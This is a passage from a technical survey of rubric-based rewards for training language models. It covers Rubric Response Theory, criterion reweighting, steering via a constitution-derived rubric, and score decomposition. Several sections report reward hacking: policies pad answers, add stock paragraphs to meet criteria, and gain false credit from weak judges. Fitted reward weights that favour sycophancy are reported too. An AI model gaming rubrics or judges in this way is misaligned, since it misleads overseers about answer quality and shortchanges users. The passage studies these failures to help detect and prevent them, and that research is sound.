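Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers. RRT treats each rollout as a student and each criterion as a question. It assumes that every rollout has a single underlying quality, $z_i$, and that better rollouts are more likely to meet every criterion:

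$$P(v_{ij} = 1) = \Phi\bigl(a_j(z_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a rollout has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply that chance rises with quality. A criterion with high discrimination separates rollouts just below its difficulty from those just above it.

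The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior belief that qualities follow a normal distribution around zero. RRT finds it by maximising

$$\sum_j \log P(v_{ij} \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prior. This expression has exactly one peak, so the answer is unique. Meeting one more criterion always raises the inferred quality if nothing else changes.

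Suppose A has a difficulty of −1, B and C have difficulties of 0, D has a difficulty of 1, and the prior variance is 1. The next table compares four answers. The third column uses a discrimination of 1 for every criterion, and the last column raises A's to 3.

| Answer meets | Weighted sum | Inferred quality | Inferred quality, A sharper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| A and C | 0.58 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
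| A and D | 0.58 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| B, C and D | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.60 |

Three of the answers tie under the weighted sum, but RRT separates them. It ranks the answer that meets A and D above the one that meets A and C because D is harder to meet. If all the criteria discriminate equally, RRT places the answer that never mentions a doctor well ahead of the other two. If A discriminates three times as sharply as the other criteria, that answer falls to last place, because any reasonably good answer should have met a criterion that is so easy and discriminates so sharply.

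These calculations don't use the five points that the rubric's author gave to urgent care. RRT would reward the referral strongly only if it estimated a high discrimination for A. The trainer uses the assigned weights again when evaluating the finished model.

A small neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The trainer first fits it to stored verdicts. During training, RRT infers the rollouts' qualities, uses them as rewards for GRPO, and then adjusts the network to better fit the new verdicts. A criterion's predicted difficulty can fall as the policy learns to meet it. Predicted difficulties correlated only moderately with actual failure rates, between 0.38 and 0.48.

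### Why fixed points cannot always be optimal

A theorem in the same paper states when fixed points give the clearest signal about quality. It measures clarity by asking how quickly a reward $T$ rises with quality, compared with how much it varies among rollouts of the same quality:

$$\text{SNR}_T(z) = \frac{\bigl(\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid z]\bigr)^2}{\text{Var}(T \mid z)}$$

No reward calculated from the verdicts can exceed a limit called the Fisher information. The proof first shows that the rate at which the average reward rises equals the covariance between the reward and the likelihood score, which is the slope of the log probability of the verdicts with respect to quality. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds this covariance. A weighted sum reaches the limit at quality $z$ only if its weights satisfy

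$$w_j \propto \frac{a_j\,\phi(u_j)}{\Phi(u_j)\,(1-\Phi(u_j))}, \qquad u_j = a_j(z - b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. These ideal weights change with quality. With the difficulties above and equal discriminations, D should have 1.5 times A's weight for rollouts of quality −1. For rollouts of quality 1, A should have 1.5 times D's weight. Among weak rollouts, meeting the hard criterion is the more informative event, and among strong ones, failing the easy criterion is.

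The theorem states that if two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed weights reach the limit at every quality level. Fixed weights could do so only if the two criteria's ideal weights kept a constant ratio. At very high quality, criterion $j$'s ideal weight approaches the straight line $a_j^2(z - b_j)$. Two such lines keep a constant ratio only if they cross zero at the same place, so the difficulties must be equal, and the ratio is then $a_1^2/a_2^2$. But for a rollout whose quality equals the shared difficulty, the ideal ratio is $a_1/a_2$. These two ratios are equal only if the discriminations are equal too.

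This result depends on the shape of the curve. If the logistic curve, another common choice in testing, replaces $\Phi$, weights proportional to $a_j$ are optimal at every quality level. The data give little reason to prefer either curve. Yazdani and colleagues tested how well the fitted model ranks verdicts, and the normal curve scored 87.1% and the logistic curve 86.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

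The theorem also concerns information about an assumed quality. It does not show that training on that quality produces better answers, or that the quality matches what a paediatrician cares about.

### What Rubric Response Theory gained

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge and eight rollouts per prompt. They also ran their own versions of POW3R and DIVA. The scores are averages over the four datasets, computed with the assigned weights.

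| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| RRT, difficulties from pass rates | 73.8 to 73.9 |
| RRT, network fixed | 75.2 |
| RRT, network updated | 75.5 |

The full RRT method beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8. Its leads were the same on the unweighted share of criteria met. The advantage disappeared when RRT took its difficulties directly from pass rates and gave every criterion the same discrimination. A group of eight rollouts gives a rough estimate of a pass rate, while the network can also draw on similar criteria from other prompts.

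On the medical and science datasets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points for all criteria of medium difficulty or harder. RRT also produced shorter answers than plain GRPO on every dataset. But with other policies, RRT met about the same share of criteria as plain GRPO, scoring 0.2 points lower with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B.

Each condition had a single training run. The confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs, so another random seed could change the order of methods that are less than a point apart. This makes the lead over POW3R especially uncertain.

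RRT's more dependable advantage is that it needs less judging. It can estimate which unjudged criterion would be most informative about the current rollouts, send it to the judge, and update its estimates before choosing the next. With half the criteria judged, the trained model stayed within 0.1 points of one trained with plain GRPO on all of them. Judging half the criteria shortened each training step by 24% to 29% on the medical and science datasets.

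The assumption of a single quality suits some rubrics better than others. Yazdani and colleagues found that the inferred quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Most of the remainder came from criteria with similar wording, which RRT counts as separate evidence although they partly repeat each other. Criteria that conflict are a more serious problem. If a rubric rewards both brevity and thorough coverage, no single quality makes an answer more likely to satisfy both. A policy that chooses between a short urgent referral and a long explanation of home care in the fever case violates the assumption in the same way.

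### Contrast is not importance

Some rollouts can pass a criterion while others fail it for reasons unrelated to its importance. If half the rollouts end with a friendly sentence, a method based on contrast will raise the weight of a criterion about friendly endings and lower the weight of a critical criterion that every rollout fails. *MetaRubric* and Focal Reward avoid this second effect by giving more weight to criteria the policy still fails, but these can include criteria that no answer could reasonably meet.

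The judge's mistakes create contrast too. Suppose no rollout explains how to take a temperature, but the judge wrongly accepts D 5% of the time. At least one rollout will then get credit for D in 56% of groups of 16. A single wrong verdict in 16 gives D a standard deviation of 0.24, almost half the maximum of 0.5, so POW3R would measure considerable contrast.

Focal Reward can magnify such an error within the same group. If the judge wrongly credits D to one of the two fever rollouts that meet only A, the new weights make D count almost three times as much as C. That rollout then outranks the two that give advice on fluids. A real first success on D would deserve the extra weight, but the method cannot distinguish it from a judging error.

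Judges seem to be least reliable on the criteria where answers differ most. Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge the same answers three times. Pairs of verdicts agreed 94.9% of the time on average, but only 88.9% on criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%.

They also flipped verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measured how closely each method's advantages matched those from clean verdicts with equal weights. A match of 100 means the advantages point in exactly the same direction. The table shows the middle of three noise levels. RRT's parameters here come from fitting each rubric separately, without the network.

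| Dataset | Fixed points | POW3R | DIVA | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 47.7 | 44.1 | 38.8 | 55.7 |
| Science | 42.3 | 38.8 | 32.5 | 50.4 |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, science | 30.0 | 27.1 | 23.6 | 39.5 |
| RubricBench | 36.1 | 32.8 | 25.7 | 39.1 |

POW3R and DIVA fell below the fixed points on every dataset, and DIVA, which lacks POW3R's limits, fell further. RRT held up better because it gives a low discrimination to a criterion whose verdicts don't fit the rest of the pattern. It lost its advantage over a simple count of met criteria when errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge was lenient towards long answers. In the second case, the errors resemble a shared quality.

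The test measures advantages, not trained models, and its noise is heavier than the disagreement between GPT-5.5's repeated verdicts. But *Rubric Dropout* reports that variance-based weights did poorly on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the concern also applies to actual training. A trainer can check for noise by judging a sample of rollouts twice. If the two verdicts on the same answer differ about as often as verdicts on different answers, the differences between answers are mostly noise, and the criterion should not gain weight. Repeating the judgment will not reveal a consistent bias. Detecting one requires a second judge or a person.

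### What floors, caps and category totals can prevent

POW3R's floor of 0.67 keeps a saturated criterion in the reward. If every rollout so far has recommended urgent care, criterion A still has two thirds of its points when one omits the recommendation. Focal Reward has no comparable floor. If one rollout in eight fails A and ranks in the middle of the group, A keeps only about 1/64 of its points before rescaling. A's weight recovers if more rollouts fail it, or if the highest-ranked ones do, but by then the policy may have begun to omit the recommendation.

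The floor does not preserve the ranking the assigned weights were meant to produce. Suppose the author raises A to 8 points, so it outweighs the other three criteria together. If A becomes saturated while half the rollouts meet each of the others, POW3R's weights move towards 5.4 for A and 10.5 for B, C and D combined. A rare answer that omits the referral but meets the other three criteria would again beat one that only sends the infant to hospital. To prevent this within one category, A would need almost 16 points.

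The cap of 1.5 limits how much weight a noisy or trivial criterion can gain. Together, the cap and the floor let one criterion's weight grow by at most a factor of 2.24 relative to another's in the same category. A criterion with 5 points therefore always outweighs one with 2, but it can end up with less weight than one with 3. The cap applies equally to real and false contrast, so it limits the effect of a bad judge's errors but doesn't correct them.

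Fixed category totals keep weight from shifting between categories, so verdicts on style cannot take weight from accuracy, however much they vary. But POW3R gives every category the same total, which overrides how people divided points between categories. If A had a category to itself and B, C and D shared another, each category would have half the weight and the two original fever answers would tie, whether A was worth 5 points or 50. If all four had separate categories, A would have only a quarter of the weight.

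Reweighting doesn't change the weight of a criterion that is alone in its category, because the factor cancels out of the formula. A trainer could therefore protect A, the referral criterion, by putting it in its own category and setting that category's total to 60% by hand. The factors could then adjust B, C and D without letting them outweigh A.

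## Changing weights to steer behaviour

The methods in the previous section change the training weights but keep the target the same. A developer may also change weights to get a different model, for example one that refuses fewer requests or flatters its users less. The developer then has to know how much the behaviour will change and what else will change with it.

### A rubric drawn from a constitution

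In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of steering on three models. They started from the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude, which describes how the model should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into a rubric of 329 criteria, each with a scoring scale and grading notes. About 60% of the criteria concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

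The team required each criterion to measure one behaviour in one direction, so that the weights could be used as controls. They replaced a criterion on political balance with two, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. They did this because a single scale would give the same score to an answer that argues both sides and one that argues neither. The rubric also covers many behaviours that the team did not plan to change, because training can shift behaviours that the reward leaves out.

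To detect sycophancy, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a second answer from the same model, and scores how much closer the first answer's assessment is to what the user wanted to hear. The judge needs both answers because praise in a single answer may be deserved.

Many of the 329 criteria rarely distinguish one answer from another on the test tasks. The experiments used the 89 criteria whose scores varied enough on at least one task or that were needed for steering.

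### Fitting the starting weights

The three models were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each one read the full constitution and a set of two to nine candidate answers, chose the best answer, then chose the best of the rest, and continued until it had ranked them all. Gaebler and colleagues then looked for weights that reproduce these rankings. The reward $r(y)$ of an answer is the weighted sum of its scores, and the probability that the model picks it from the remaining candidates is

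$$P(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model should pick them first with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable.

The same model ranked the answers and scored them on the criteria, and the team later trained that model. The starting weights therefore describe how the model's own scores predict its own rankings, and if it misreads an answer, the error can affect both. The test results are more independent because a different model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged political lean, helpfulness and harm, and the sycophancy test only compares numerical ratings.

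Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution it had just been given discourages sycophancy. This is weak evidence that Gemma prefers flattery, because the weight is one of 89 fitted to about 800 rankings, and the criteria overlap. But a reward using these weights would favour flattery whatever the reason, and the developer can see this fault before training.

### How the team changed the weights

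For political lean and helpfulness, the new reward is

$$r' = r_0 + \frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma_{\text{pol}}\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}}) + \beta_{\text{help}}\,\sigma_{\text{harm}} \sum_{i \in H} g_i$$

Here $r_0$ is the fitted reward, each $g$ is a score on one criterion, and $H$ is a set of four helpfulness criteria, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult. The two $\sigma$ values are the standard deviations of the fitted reward among the political and the harm-related candidate answers. With $\beta_{\text{lean}} = 1$, an answer that scores one level higher on conservative argument and one level lower on liberal argument gains one standard deviation of reward. The team also tried infinite values of $\beta$, where the choice depends on the targeted criteria and the rest of the reward only breaks ties.

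For each training prompt, the model learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate the highest-reward answer from a fixed pool of candidates. The pools, prompts and training settings stayed the same, so only the selected answers differed between weightings. This isolates the effect of the weights, but it doesn't show what would happen in reinforcement learning, where the policy can find high-scoring answers outside the pools.

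The pools were also unusually varied because the team instructed models to write strong and weak arguments for each political side. Repeated sampling from one model had given answers that were too similar. The same change of weights would probably have less effect with ordinary rollouts, which vary less.

### Which behaviours moved

All three models became more conservative as $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ rose, including on seven groups of topics that Gaebler and colleagues had kept out of training. The steered models covered a range comparable to that of existing open and closed models on the same questions, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

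Putting more weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful and more harmful. The test used only prompts for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe one, so some increase in harm was almost unavoidable. The result shows that a developer can choose a point on this trade-off, but it doesn't show how much harm the same weights would add on ordinary prompts.

In the sycophancy test, the models rated the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. A heavier penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The effect carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to written arguments, which were not in the training data. The strongest penalties made the gap smaller than in the comparison models but did not eliminate it. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the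 remaining gap to grading errors, because a flattering answer that the judge gives a low sycophancy score can be selected even under an infinite penalty.

| | Gemma | Qwen | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight on sycophancy | Positive | Near zero | Negative |
| Political range, against existing models | Reached or passed both ends | Reached or passed both ends | Comparable |
| Fitted reward's agreement with other reward models on helpfulness and harm | About as high as theirs with one another | About as high as theirs with one another | Lower (correlations of 0.35 to 0.45) |
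| Instruction following after steering | Mostly above the untrained model | Mostly below | Mostly below |

Each model had its own judge, its own starting weights and some of its own candidates, so any of these could have caused the differences between models. Each setting also had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between runs.

### What else moved

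Changing the political weights left harmfulness fairly stable. But putting more weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, most clearly Gemma with a strong conservative weighting. A developer who set Gemma's political lean and then adjusted its helpfulness would have to set the lean again.

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little. Whether instruction-following scores rose or fell depended on the model and not consistently on the weights, so the fine-tuning itself more likely caused the changes. Without a control run, a developer could easily blame the new weights for a drop in these scores.

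Another experiment tested whether a rubric can keep an unwanted preference out of the reward. The models recommended one of two jobs to a person whose name suggested a man or a woman. The team altered the preference labels so that as many as 100% favoured the stereotypical job. Ordinary neural reward models passed this bias on to the trained models, while rubric-based rewards hardly did. The rubric measures whether a person's gender changes the recommendation, but not which gender benefits, so the reward cannot directly favour the stereotype.

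The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because its weights were fitted to 200 altered pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, whereas the neural models were trained only on 400 altered pairs. The difference in results still fits the explanation, and it suggests that the choice of criteria can limit a reward more than the choice of weights does.

### Weights that follow the policy's errors

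*MetaRubric*, which gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy still fails, updates its weights between stages of training. After each stage, a judge grades a sample of up to 96 answers to measure the failure rates. If $L_g$ is the failure rate of group $g$ and $\bar L$ the average over groups, the group's adjustment changes by

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + 0.1\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

and every criterion in the group has its base weight multiplied by $e^{\tau_g}$. A group that the policy fails 40 percentage points more often than average gains about 4% in weight per stage.

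The paper illustrates the idea with a medical research question. One criterion gives 6 points for using the evidence correctly, and another deducts 6 for overstating it. When the policy overstates more often than it misuses evidence, the weights change to +5 and −8. An answer that uses the evidence correctly but also overstates it used to score 6 − 6 = 0, the same as an answer that does neither. It now scores −3, below the answer that does neither.

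The illustration changes the weights by more than the method allows in its HealthBench experiments, where no weight may move by more than a factor of 1.2. A weight of 6, for example, stays between 5 and 7.2. Another rule keeps the weights of more severe criteria above those of less severe ones within each type. Neither rule prevents compensation. The HealthBench base weights are 4, 5, 6 and 8. If A in the fever rubric starts at 6, B at 5, and C and D at 4, A can rise to at most 7.2, while the other three together cannot fall below 10.8 and so still outweigh it.

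*MetaRubric* also rewrites unclear criteria between stages and checks whether the answer contains evidence for each award. Freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered the 4B models' scores by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical conversations, and by 4.40 on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays. Changing the wording mattered more than changing the weights on HealthBench-Hard, but the reverse was true on MMOral-OPG.

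### Why the final weights do not describe the training

The next table shows what happened when the team trained a new model with the final rubric from the start. If that rubric were simply a better one, the new model would get the same result. The scores for the frozen initial rubric are calculated from the drops above.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
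| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Initial rubric, frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Ordinary GRPO, initial rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Rubric changing between stages | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Retraining with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on MMOral-OPG. It did no better than the initial rubric.

Suppose training on the fever rubric starts with 9 points on A and 1 each on B, C and D, and half the rollouts meet only A while the other half meet B, C and D. The answers that send the infant to hospital score 9 against 3 for the others and have an advantage of +1, so the policy learns to recommend urgent care. Once every rollout does so, the trainer changes the weights to 3, 5, 2 and 2 to teach the other criteria. A is then saturated, so its small weight does no harm. If the trainer had used these weights from the start, the answers with a referral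 would have scored 3 against 9, and training would have removed the referral.

The experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from the weights, because the final rubric also has different wording. By the end of training, the method had revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. The experiment also ran each setting only once. Dr. GRPO, an alternative training method, reached 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard without this rubric adaptation, so a changing rubric is not the only way to get such a gain. Still, the gaps of about 4 points are a good reason to save every set of weights with the model checkpoints it produced, and not to publish the last set as a description of the reward.

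### Doubling a weight need not double its effect

When a reward is used to select the best candidate from a pool, a weight has no effect until it is large enough to change which candidate wins. This example has four prompts like the fever case, each with two candidates. On the first three prompts, one candidate meets only A. The other meets B, C and D on the first prompt, B and C on the second, and only C on the third. On the fourth prompt, one candidate meets only B and the other only C. The table shows how many of the four selected answers meet each criterion, with B, C and D at their usual 3, 2 and 2 points.

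| Weight on A | Meet A | Meet B | Meet C | Meet D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling A from 4 to 8 triples the number of referrals, and doubling it again changes nothing. No weight can produce a referral on the fourth prompt, because neither candidate contains one. Advice on fluids also disappears, although its weight stayed the same.

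A heavier weight on one criterion can also raise the pass rate on another. Suppose that 80% of the answers that ask for the temperature (B) also explain how to take it (D), compared with 20% of the other answers. If a heavier weight on B raises its pass rate from 50% to 90% only by making the model favour the B-passing answers it already gives, D's pass rate rises from 50% to 74%. The same effect increased harmfulness under a heavier helpfulness weight, even though the team never changed the weights on the harm criteria.

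A large change in weight can also have little effect. When Yu and colleagues cut the reference rubric's share of the reward from 62.5% to 37.5%, with the rest going to the policy's own rubric, results changed by no more than 1.3%. This is probably because the two rubrics favour many of the same answers.

### A fault that heavier weights did not repair

Most rubrics reward an answer for what it includes. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analysed, such criteria carry 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about what to avoid carry 8.6%. A natural response to long and careless answers is to give more weight to the criteria about what to avoid.

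In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts and used a language model to choose the increases in rubric weights. They also tested their own reward, FORK. Precision is the percentage of an answer's sentences that are necessary and correct. The win rate compares each trained model with the untrained one.

| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Answer length | Win rate |
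|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Weighted sum, more weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

After training with the heavier weights, the answers were almost four times as long as before. The win rate rose a little on these prompts and fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. Larger increases might do more, since doubling weights that make up 8.6% of the total only raises their share to about 16%. But reweighting can only affect faults that some criterion describes, and a criterion against recommending a particular drug does not penalise padding, however heavily it is weighted.

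Adding two general criteria, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, did not help much either. The answers still averaged 8,457 in length and won 4.3% of comparisons. FORK instead measures precision sentence by sentence and combines it with coverage in an F-score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is rubric coverage, and a larger $\beta$ gives coverage more weight. Because the formula multiplies the two, a very low value of either keeps the reward low. However, $\beta$ controls the balance between them only roughly. Raising it from 1 to 1.25 increased coverage from 32.5 to 35.8 and lowered precision from 53.2 to 49.0. Raising it to 2 lowered precision further, to 43.6, without increasing coverage.

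### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Some compromises never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a judge grades three answers to the feverish infant's parent from 0 to 1 on how clearly they convey urgency and how well they explain what to do in the meantime. The last three columns show the total for different weights on urgency, with the rest of the weight on explanation.

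| Answer | Urgency | Explanation | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short referral | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Mixed answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long guide | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

All three answers lie on the Pareto frontier, which means that no answer is at least as good as another on both measures and better on one. Yet the mixed answer never gets the highest total, because it scores 0.50 whatever the weights, while the better of the other two always scores at least 0.55. On a graph, the mixed answer lies below the straight line between the other two, which makes the frontier non-convex.

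At a weight of 49% the long guide wins, and at 51% the short referral does, so a developer cannot get a compromise between these extremes by adjusting the weight. GRPO also discourages the mixed answer. If these three answers are the rollouts in a group and the weights are equal, the mixed answer has an advantage of −1.41 and the others have +0.71 each.

Multiplying the two grades would select the mixed answer, which scores 0.25 against 0.18 for each of the others. Requiring at least 0.4 on both measures would also select it. But a developer should first ask whether the compromise is worth having, because a model that gave each extreme answer half the time would average 0.55 on both measures, better than the mixed answer. That average doesn't help a parent who receives one answer, but it may be acceptable where each user sees many.

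Ryu and colleagues also trained a model on the simple average of precision and coverage. It scored 55.3 on precision but only 26.2 on coverage, and they observed that precision compensated for low coverage during training. A dented frontier does not explain this result, because the model trained with the F-score had a higher simple average, 42.9 against 40.8, and training on the average did not find it. A poor compromise can therefore come from the optimisation as well as from the shape of the frontier, so a developer should compare the existing models under the new weights before concluding that no weight would work.

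### A procedure for changing a weight

The first step is to state the fault as a pass rate, such as "the model recommends urgent care in 60% of cases that need it", and check that the judge can detect it. *MetaRubric* has a good test for this. It took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that justified the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If a criterion fails this test, a larger weight mostly rewards vague statements, so the criterion or the judge needs to change first.

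The next step is to change the weights in one group of criteria and leave the others alone. Each group contains all the criteria that concern the same behaviour, such as B and D for temperature. If two groups change at once, you cannot tell which caused a side effect.

Before training, it helps to apply the new weights to the stored verdicts and record the pass rate you expect for every criterion, including those whose weights stay the same. Testing an infinite weight on the target criterion also shows the most that selection could achieve. If even that weight changes few of the selected answers, the candidates are too similar, and you need better examples instead of a larger weight.

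It is best to train from the checkpoint you intend to continue from, since an untrained policy and a partly trained one can learn different things from the same weights. It is also best to run a control with the old weights and, if resources allow, to repeat both runs with several random seeds.

The final step is to compare the results with the prediction for each criterion. The comparison should cover the untouched criteria, some held-out criteria and answer length, and should use a judge from a different family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, marked as met many of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet. Such disagreements covered 27.5% of these criteria before additive training and 44% to 46% after it, so a developer who relied on the related judge would have missed much of the damage.

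If the pass rate on a criterion whose weight was not changed shifts by more than the control runs differ from one another, developers can treat the shift as an effect of the new weight and decide whether it is worth accepting before they adjust another group. Pass rates are a better basis for this decision than total scores, because totals calculated with the old and new weights are not directly comparable.

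## Keeping scores comparable when weights change

Suppose a policy answers many parents of feverish infants. It recommends urgent care (A) in 40% of its answers, uses or asks for the temperature (B) in 60%, and meets the criteria on fluids (C) and on taking a temperature (D) in 90% each. With the original weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, its average score is

$$\frac{5(0.4) + 3(0.6) + 2(0.9) + 2(0.9)}{12} = 0.617$$

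If the developer changes the weights to 2, 2, 4 and 4, the same answers average 0.767. The score rises by 0.15, although six out of ten answers still omit the advice to seek urgent care.

### Splitting a change in score

Often the weights and the policy change together. Let $w_j$ be criterion $j$'s share of the total weight and $p_j$ its pass rate before the change, and let $w'_j$ and $p'_j$ be the values afterwards. The change in the average score is then

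$$S' - S = \sum_j w_j\,(p'_j - p_j) + \sum_j (w'_j - w_j)\,p'_j$$

The first sum, the behaviour part, multiplies the old weights by the change in pass rates. The second, the weight part, multiplies the change in weights by the new pass rates. The identity holds because the new answers' score under the old weights, $\sum_j w_j p'_j$, is added in the first sum and subtracted in the second.

Suppose that after more training, A's pass rate falls from 40% to 30%, B's stays at 60%, and C's and D's rise from 90% to 95%. The developer also changes the weights as above.

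| | Weights 5, 3, 2, 2 | Weights 2, 2, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 0.617 | 0.767 |
| New answers | 0.592 | 0.783 |

The score rises from 0.617 to 0.783. The change in behaviour contributes −0.025 and the change in weights contributes +0.192, so the new weights account for more than the whole gain.

One could also measure behaviour with the new weights. The new answers then score 0.017 higher than the old ones, and the weight part is 0.15. The two calculations give opposite answers about whether the policy improved because a lost referral counts differently under the old and new weights. Evelyn Kitagawa, who used this kind of decomposition to compare populations in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955), averaged the two versions. Here the average behaviour part is −0.004, which hides the disagreement. It is better for the developer to publish all four scores and say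 which weights it considers right for judging the policy.

If every prompt has its own rubric, the developer applies the identity to each prompt and averages the results. The identity doesn't cover vetoes or grouped criteria, but the table with four scores works for any scoring rule.

### When a pass stops meaning the same thing

Keeping the rubric weights fixed prevents weight changes from affecting scores. A higher score still may not mean a better answer, because training can change what passing a criterion indicates about the answer.

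Suppose that half of a policy's answers are careful and half are careless. Before training, 80% of the careful answers and 20% of the careless ones explain how to take a temperature (D), so 80% of the answers that meet D are careful. Training then teaches the policy to add a standard paragraph about thermometers to 95% of its answers of both kinds. D's pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, but now only half the answers that meet it are careful. The identity correctly counts the whole rise as a change in behaviour, even though the answers didn't become more careful.

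The same can happen to an important criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one answer from an additively trained model runs for 2,165 characters before advising the reader to call 911. A judge could credit that answer for recommending emergency care, although a frightened reader might never get that far. Yazdani and colleagues' method adjusts to criteria that become easier during training, but it assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion, and a memorised paragraph can break that assumption.

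### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

A policy's score can rise without its answers improving, either because the judge credits criteria the answers don't meet or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the same answers with the same criteria and weights, so any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's score comes from the judges.

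Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Domain and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
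| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the panel soon considered most of the new credit undeserved. Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs with 14B and 32B models, the share the panel rejected also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rejected share can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any faster. If real improvements fall from 60 points per interval to 20 while false credit stays at 40, the rejected share rises from 40% to 67%. The panel's scores help show whether the policy is still improving. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, they rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The policy had improved on the rubric, but the later gains in the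 training judge's scores were false.

HealthBench scores, judged by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then ended at 0.277. The paper reports this drop as a loss of 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from its published scores is 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the final score was 0.316, close to the peak of 0.319.

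The panel is a less reliable reference for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of about 80 in both domains, the same as the panel's members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of the credit that the panel denied to GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have been deserved.

The team also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. Criterion A in the fever rubric allows all three errors. A judge might credit an answer that says "see a doctor" without urgency, infer urgency from a list of warning signs, or accept a general remark that fevers in infants can be serious. GPT-4o-mini made about seven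 times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in similar proportions, so a better judge makes fewer errors but still makes every kind.

### Comparing answers without the rubric

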